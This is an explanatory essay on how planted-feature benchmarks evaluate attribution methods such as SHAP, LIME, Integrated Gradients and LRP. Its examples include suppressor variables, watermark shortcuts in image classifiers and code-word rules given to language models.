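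In the two nonlinear tasks, the planted answer uses the same formula as Gradient×Input. That method still did badly because Katakam applies the formula to the rule that generated the labels instead of to the trained network, which can differ a lot from that rule. Suppose two classes have the scores 3x₁ + x₂ and 3x₁ − x₂. Only x₂ determines which score is higher, so a network can label every case correctly while ignoring x₁. At the input (1, 1), the planted answer would still give x₁ three times as much credit as x₂.

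The networks also got every training label right, including those that random noise had changed, so they must have memorized some of the noise, perhaps using features unrelated to the labels. A method that credits those features may be describing the network correctly. AGOP-IxG gave these features the least credit in every task, but its filter is designed to suppress what is specific to individual cases. Its lead may therefore show how well it recovers the labeling rule rather than how well it explains the network.

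The synthetic benchmark in *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) uses a different target, a ranking of up to 1,000 features by their causal effect in the system that generated the data. In the main version, the paper's own method receives that system's true mechanisms.

### When a miss is an error

A model that depends on only one feature is additive, so leave-one-out, the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and Integrated Gradients all give that feature the whole change in output and the others zero, if they share a baseline. The choice of value function doesn't matter either in Zhou and colleagues' design, because random labels make the planted feature independent of the rest. The gradient can still be zero where the output has levelled off, even though the model depends on the feature.

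In such a case, a method's defenders can't say there is no fact about the credit, and it is hard for them to name a useful question that the wrong feature would answer. The attention weights on the beer reviews are the best example, because the articles were the only words that predicted the label and attention barely picked them out. These misses are good evidence of method error, but they don't by themselves show where the error lies. SHAP's 69% could reflect too few samples, a poor division of the picture into regions, or a network that really did respond to the birds.

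Passing a planted-feature test is much less informative than failing one, because experimenters choose cases where the correct credit is clear. Methods that all find the alarm's heat sensor still disagree about how much credit its smoke detectors should get. Zhang and colleagues' white pixels interact, because the network returns a remainder, but they are interchangeable, so a method only has to give them equal credit. The grading also rescales the scores, so the test doesn't check how much credit the pixels get in total. So for features that interact, passing these tests is no evidence against the indeterminacy reading.

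The best method also changes from test to test, as the different-questions reading predicts. The error reading can explain this too, if each method has flaws that only some tests expose, such as LIME's trouble with nonlinear rules. But several wins favor the different-questions reading, because the gradient won when the correct answer was the effect of a tiny step, and SHAPR won when the correct answer was a Shapley value with inference. Still, a method that wins only when its own formula defines the correct answer may be useless for its users' question. To find out, experimenters have to start from that question and, when features overlap or interact, decide what a correct answer would be.

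## Planted features whose importance is itself disputed

Experimenters can know exactly how a model uses a planted feature and still disagree about whether that feature deserves credit. This happens with suppressors, features that carry no information about the target but help a model cancel noise in another feature.

Suppose a model has to predict whether a patient is sick (z = 1) or healthy (z = −1). A blood test returns x₁ = z + d, where d is a disturbance unrelated to the illness and equally likely to be 1 or −1. A second instrument measures only the disturbance, so x₂ = d.

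The second reading is useless by itself, because it is as likely to be 1 in sick patients as in healthy ones. The blood test settles the matter when it returns 2 or −2, but half the time it returns 0, and a model that sees nothing else has to guess. Such a model is right 75% of the time. A model with both readings can subtract one from the other:

x₁ − x₂ = (z + d) − d = z

The best model is therefore f = x₁ − x₂, which is always right. Now take a sick patient whose disturbance is −1. Her readings are x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1, and the model's output is 1. With a baseline of zero, which is also the average of both readings, the methods give these attributions:

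| Method | Blood test, x₁ | Second instrument, x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Leave-one-out, Integrated Gradients, Shapley value with independent replacement | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value with inference | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 |

Leave-one-out gives x₂ all the credit because x₁ is already at its baseline. The Shapley value with inference splits the credit because neither reading alone gives any information about this patient, while the two together determine the diagnosis. Pattern, a method that Stefan Haufe and others proposed in 2014, measures how each feature varies with the model's output across the whole dataset, so it returns the same list for every patient. It gives x₂ no credit because the output equals z and the disturbance doesn't vary with z.

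### Counting the suppressor's credit as an error

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, treat any credit for x₂ as a false positive. They accept that most attribution methods are meant to find features that influence the model's decision. But they argue that readers usually assume a highlighted feature is related to the target, so a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target.

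In their medical example, a marker for a disease has different normal levels in men and women, but the disease is equally common in both. A good model uses the patient's sex to correct the marker. A clinician who sees a high importance score for sex may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work out what popular methods do in a more general case, where both features contain random noise. The noise has standard deviation s₁ in the informative feature and s₂ in the suppressor, and the correlation between the two is c. The weights of the best linear model then satisfy

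w₂ / w₁ = −c·s₁/s₂

If c is 0.8 and s₁ is three times s₂, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large as the informative feature's. Looking only at the top-ranked features therefore doesn't exclude suppressors.

When the noise is correlated, the gradient, LIME, Integrated Gradients, permutation importance and both versions of SHAP give credit to the suppressor, x₂. Pattern gives it none. A Shapley value also gives it none if the value function measures how well a set of features predicts the target and the weights come from a single model, not a new one for each set. Faithfulness metrics that delete features have the same bias as the methods they evaluate. Deleting x₂ brings the noise back, so a method scores higher for crediting x₂.

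In the image benchmark, Wilming and colleagues made pictures of 8 × 8 pixels. A signal that depended on the class appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a disturbance that didn't depend on the class appeared in the upper left and upper right. The right half of a picture therefore contained no information about the class, but a classifier could use the upper right corner to correct for the disturbance in the upper left. The team trained linear classifiers on 100 datasets of 1,000 pictures at each of five signal strengths.

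Even when the classifiers were nearly perfect, LIME, SHAP, permutation importance and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) credited the upper right corner. Permutation importance and LRP gave it much more credit than they gave the lower left corner, which contained signal without the disturbance. On a score for separating signal pixels from the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, LIME levelled off at about 0.6. Pattern and three related methods came close to 1.

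The winning methods did well because they describe the training data, which is what the benchmark rewards. The correct answer consists of the pixels that vary with the class, and Pattern, one of the winners, measures how each pixel varies with the output of a classifier that nearly always gets the class right. Two other winners, which extend Pattern to neural networks, produced maps for single pictures that closely matched the method's average map over all pictures and barely resembled the picture itself.

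*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extended the idea to neural networks and harder tasks. The networks classified pictures of T-shaped or L-shaped blocks on a noisy background. Blurring the noise makes neighboring pixels similar, so a network can use a background pixel next to a block to estimate the noise inside the block, which makes that pixel a suppressor. Of the sixteen attribution methods tested, popular ones often did not significantly outperform random maps or edge detectors.

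In one of these tasks, each picture contains both blocks, and each block is either lighter or darker than the background. The class is 0 if the blocks match and 1 if they don't. A pixel in the T-shaped block is lighter than the background in half the pictures of each class, so by itself it has no association with the class. Under a definition of importance that requires such an association, no pixel is important, even though the two blocks together determine the class.

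Clark and colleagues count the pixels of both blocks as important anyway, because they also accept features that are associated with the target "by construction". They call the result equivalent to the earlier definition, but it isn't for single pixels in this task. Crediting the blocks is sensible, but x₂ is in a similar position. It gives no information about the diagnosis on its own, but settles the sick patient's diagnosis once the model also has x₁. A defender of the definition can reply that the class determines how the blocks look, while illness doesn't determine the disturbance. That is a real difference in how the data were generated, but nobody could detect it from the model's formula.

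### The case for crediting the suppressor

If the second instrument breaks and returns 0, the output for the sick patient falls from 1 to 0 and no longer indicates whether she is ill. An engineer who maintains the instruments needs a method that credits x₂.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, question whether a model like this "uses" the suppressor at all. In a nearly identical example, they say that intervening on the suppressor would not affect the output. That is true if the intervention changes the disturbance itself, because when d rises by 1, both readings rise by 1 and their difference stays the same. But changing only the number in the x₂ column does change the output. As with the unused copy of a feature, the answer depends on whether the question is about the outside world or the numbers the program receives.

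A stronger point in their favor is that the same formula can work both in data where x₂ is informative and in data where it is not. Imagine a second hospital where the two readings are independent and sick patients tend to have a high x₁ and a low x₂. The model f = x₁ − x₂ could work well there too, but x₂ would now be informative. For a patient with the same readings, the gradient, leave-one-out and Integrated Gradients would return the same scores as in the first hospital, because the function, input and baseline are unchanged.

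A method that uses only those three things can't tell the hospitals apart, so it can't meet the requirement that credit imply an association with the target, however accurately it computes its scores. A scientist who reads the scores as a list of an illness's signs makes a wrong-target error, but an engineer who uses them to see what the output depends on does not.

Haufe and colleagues want researchers to define the problem before they judge the methods. They complain that LIME's inventors never said which features it should highlight, so importance meant whatever the algorithm computed. They expect different uses to need different definitions of a correct explanation, which fits the different-questions reading.

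But they also argue that association with the target is necessary for almost everything people want from attributions, including scientific discovery, choosing treatments and checking models. This is convincing for discovery, because x₂ is not a sign of the illness, and for treatment, because removing the disturbance would not cure anyone. It is less convincing for checking models. An auditor may want to know whether changing the entry for sex would change a program's decision, which it can do even if sex doesn't predict the target. The score doesn't show whether the program uses sex as a shortcut or to correct another measurement. She may well need to know that too, and she has to look at the data to find out.

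So whether a method is wrong to credit x₂ depends on whether we are asking about the model or the data. For the blood test we can answer both questions exactly, because we know the formula and how the readings arise. With a trained image classifier, even the question about the model can be hard to answer.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP to explain a classifier that told horses from cars, and the map highlighted a photographer's watermark. The watermark appeared more often in one class than the other, so they took the map as evidence that the classifier had learned a shortcut. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether attribution methods would highlight a watermark even if it had not been a shortcut in training.

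The study used 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs to make three versions of a dataset. In the class-tied version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark near the top. In the balanced version, half of each had one, so the watermark was unrelated to the animal. The third version had no watermarks. The study trained 25 networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points.

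The table shows each group's average AUROC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen dog a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat.

| Training data | Tested on class-tied data | Tested on balanced data | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-tied | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The class-tied networks had learned the shortcut. Their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped predicting the animal, while the balanced networks did equally well on all three test sets.

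Clark and colleagues then explained the networks' outputs for 1,440 test pictures per split, each with and without the watermark. They used Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, two versions of LRP, and Deconvolution, which is related to Guided Backpropagation. For each map, they took absolute values and computed the ratio of the average credit per watermark pixel to the average credit per pixel in the whole picture.

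These are the average ratios for Integrated Gradients on pictures of cats:

| Training data | Watermark present | Watermark absent |
|---|---|---|
| Class-tied | 1.89 | 1.11 |
| Balanced | 1.72 | 1.03 |
| No watermarks | 2.44 | 1.17 |

An edge detector had similar ratios on the same pictures, 1.79 and 1.07, much as in the 2018 comparison with Guided Backpropagation.

Clark and colleagues calculated R², the share of the variation in the ratio that each factor accounts for. The presence of a watermark in the picture accounted for 45% to 67%, depending on the method, while the type of training, class-tied or balanced, accounted for only 2% to 3%. The ratio was still consistently a little higher after class-tied training. They conclude that these methods respond mainly to salient parts of the picture, meaning bright or sharply outlined ones, and only a little to what the network learned.

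The 3% figure covers only the comparison between class-tied and balanced training. Training accounted for considerably more of the variation, 8% to 31%, when Clark and colleagues included the networks that had never seen a watermark. Contrary to what people who look for shortcuts expect, those networks gave the watermark the most credit under every method.

A second experiment reversed the color encoding so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest. The pictures looked the same to a person, and newly trained networks classified them about as well. But Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP now gave the watermark's area less credit when the watermark was present. Integrated Gradients did the same for the networks trained with watermarks. Deconvolution and the other version of LRP still gave the area more credit.

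Clark and colleagues infer that the methods whose attributions reversed respond to raw pixel values. The baseline offers a more specific explanation. Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP compared the picture with an input of zeros, which is black in the normal encoding and white in the reversed one. A bright watermark is far from black and close to white, so its distance from the baseline shrinks when the encoding changes. The two maps therefore address different questions, one about contrast with black and the other about contrast with white, and neither shows whether the network learned a shortcut.

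A study of 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles gave similar results for brightness. When vehicles tended to be brighter than animals in training, AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced data, so the networks had learned to use brightness. Yet every attribution method except Deconvolution gave brightness more credit in brightened photographs and less in darkened ones, regardless of how the networks had been trained.

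### Does the watermark change the output?

These results are strong evidence against the common practice of inferring that a network learned a shortcut because an attribution map highlights a watermark. That inference will often be wrong, since the ratio for the networks with the shortcut, 1.89, lies between the ratios for the two groups without it. A drop in performance on balanced data identified the shortcut much more clearly than any of the maps did.

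It is harder to say whether the maps are wrong about what affects the output. A network that has never seen a watermark may react strongly to one, much as Zhang and colleagues' hand-built network reacted erratically to unfamiliar colors. The AUROC of these networks fell from 0.90 without watermarks to 0.87 on balanced data and 0.85 on class-tied data, so the watermark changed some of their outputs. The larger drop on class-tied data, where most watermarks were on dogs, suggests that the watermark shifted the outputs slightly toward cat. If so, the methods correctly gave it credit, and the mistake would be to assume that credit shows what a network learned.

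This defense works less well for the balanced networks, which ranked the animals about equally well with and without watermarks. But a correct method could give high scores to individual watermark pixels. A network that has learned to subtract the watermark from the animal underneath depends on those pixels as f depends on x₂, and their positive and negative effects may cancel. Clark and colleagues dropped the signs before adding the scores, so effects that cancel in the output still count as credit, as they did for Yang and Kim's dog-like patches.

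One can decide whether the watermark matters by measuring how far the output moves when the watermark is added to an otherwise identical picture, relative to how much the output usually varies between pictures. Clark and colleagues ran every network on both versions of each picture but compared the attributions, not the outputs. Integrated Gradients could also use the unmarked picture as its baseline. All the credit would then go to pixels that the watermark changed, and the signed scores would add up to the change in the output.

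Suppose the watermark changed the output a lot in the class-tied networks and hardly at all in the balanced ones. Maps that gave it similar credit in both would then misrepresent its importance to each network, which would favor the method-error reading. If it changed the output most in the networks that had never seen it, their high ratios would correctly reflect its effect on the output but would be useless as evidence of a shortcut.

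### Rules that a language model has to follow

Experimenters can plant a rule in a language model without training it, by writing the rule into its instructions. Delaunay (2026) did this in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* with decision models, which read a text and return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing a reply. The models had to judge how urgently a patient needed care, and Delaunay instructed them to answer "immediate" if certain code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt", appeared in an otherwise routine medical note.

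In some of the 86 cases, a single code word was enough. In others, any one of two or three words was enough, or the note had to contain two code words. Delaunay put each case to the model as a multiple-choice question and as a yes-or-no question, for 172 tests per model.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Tests in which it obeyed the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tev1-0.8B | 0.8 | 33.7% |
| Tev1-4B | 4 | 91.3% |
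| Nimble-9B | 9 | 94.2% |
| Clef-Flash-9B | 9 | 88.4% |
| Clef-27B | 27 | 96.5% |

The smallest model followed every either-or rule in the yes-or-no format but failed on multiple-choice questions and on rules that needed both words. Delaunay therefore graded the methods on the four smaller models, using only tests where the model had followed the rule.

The grade is the share of code words among a method's top k words, where k is the number of code words in the note. One method is KernelSHAP applied to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which keep changing noticeably even when the probability p is close to 1.

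| Rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Either of two | 0.714 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Any of three | 0.643 | 0.571 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Both of two | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.981 |

Each row is based on only 22 to 28 tests, so small differences, such as 0.981 against 1.000, mean little. The obedience rates imply that many more tests should have qualified.

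Leave-one-out did badly on the either-or rules for the same reason that it gives the alarm's smoke detectors no credit. When the note contained both code words, removing one left the probability of "immediate" between 0.97 and 0.999. This confirms that either word was enough for the models, and that leave-one-out correctly measured the effect of removing one. Delaunay's grading gives leave-one-out a low score because it treats every code word in the note as important, whether or not the answer depends on that word.

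KernelSHAP found all the code words, but its scores can't tell a user which rule the model followed. Let v be 1 when the model answers "immediate" and 0 when it doesn't. Under the either-or rule, each word has a Shapley value of ½, as each of the alarm's smoke detectors did. Under the rule that needs both words, v is 1 only when both are present, but the Shapley value is the same:

½[(0 − 0) + (1 − 0)] = ½

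Leave-one-out gives each word 0 under the either-or rule and 1 under the rule that needs both. It scored lower on the benchmark, but it distinguishes two rules that KernelSHAP treats alike. The difference would matter to a hospital, because deleting one stray word would fix the decision under the rule that needs both words but not under the either-or rule.

Delaunay recovers the rule by measuring the interaction between the words. In the simplest case, where the note contains just these two code words, this is

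v(both) − v("velvet" only) − v("cobalt" only) + v(neither)

The result is −1 for the either-or rule and 1 for the rule that needs both words. Delaunay averaged such differences over other words in the note. Using probabilities, the method identified the right words and the right type of rule in 82.1% of the tests with two alternatives and 57.1% of those with three. Using log-odds, it did so in 100% and 89.3%. For rules that needed both words, probabilities did better, with 100% against 92% for log-odds.

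The interaction measures how the words work together, and calculating it doesn't require dividing credit between them. Knowing the rule is enough to establish facts of this sort. If the rule is "velvet or cobalt" and the note contains both words, either word is sufficient, so neither is necessary. If the rule is "velvet and cobalt", both words are necessary and neither is sufficient alone. A method is wrong if its results contradict any of these facts about a model that follows the rule.

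The rule doesn't determine how credit should be divided among the words. When any one of three words is enough, the Shapley value gives each a third of the credit, and the Banzhaf value gives each less. Delaunay checks only whether the code words rank above the rest of the note, so both would get full marks. KernelSHAP's perfect scores are therefore good evidence that it finds the relevant words, but they are no evidence that a third is the right share.

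A different benchmark could reverse the result on the same model. If importance meant the leave-one-out score, as it does for Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, leave-one-out would be perfect on the either-or rules, and KernelSHAP would be wrong to give the words any credit while both are present. Under Wilming and colleagues' definition, both methods would be wrong on the blood test, where they credit a reading that has no association with the illness. Each benchmark's correct answers depend on a definition of importance, so a method that fails is wrong only relative to that definition. The failure should worry a user who means the same thing by "important", such as a scientist who runs SHAP to find the signs of a disease.
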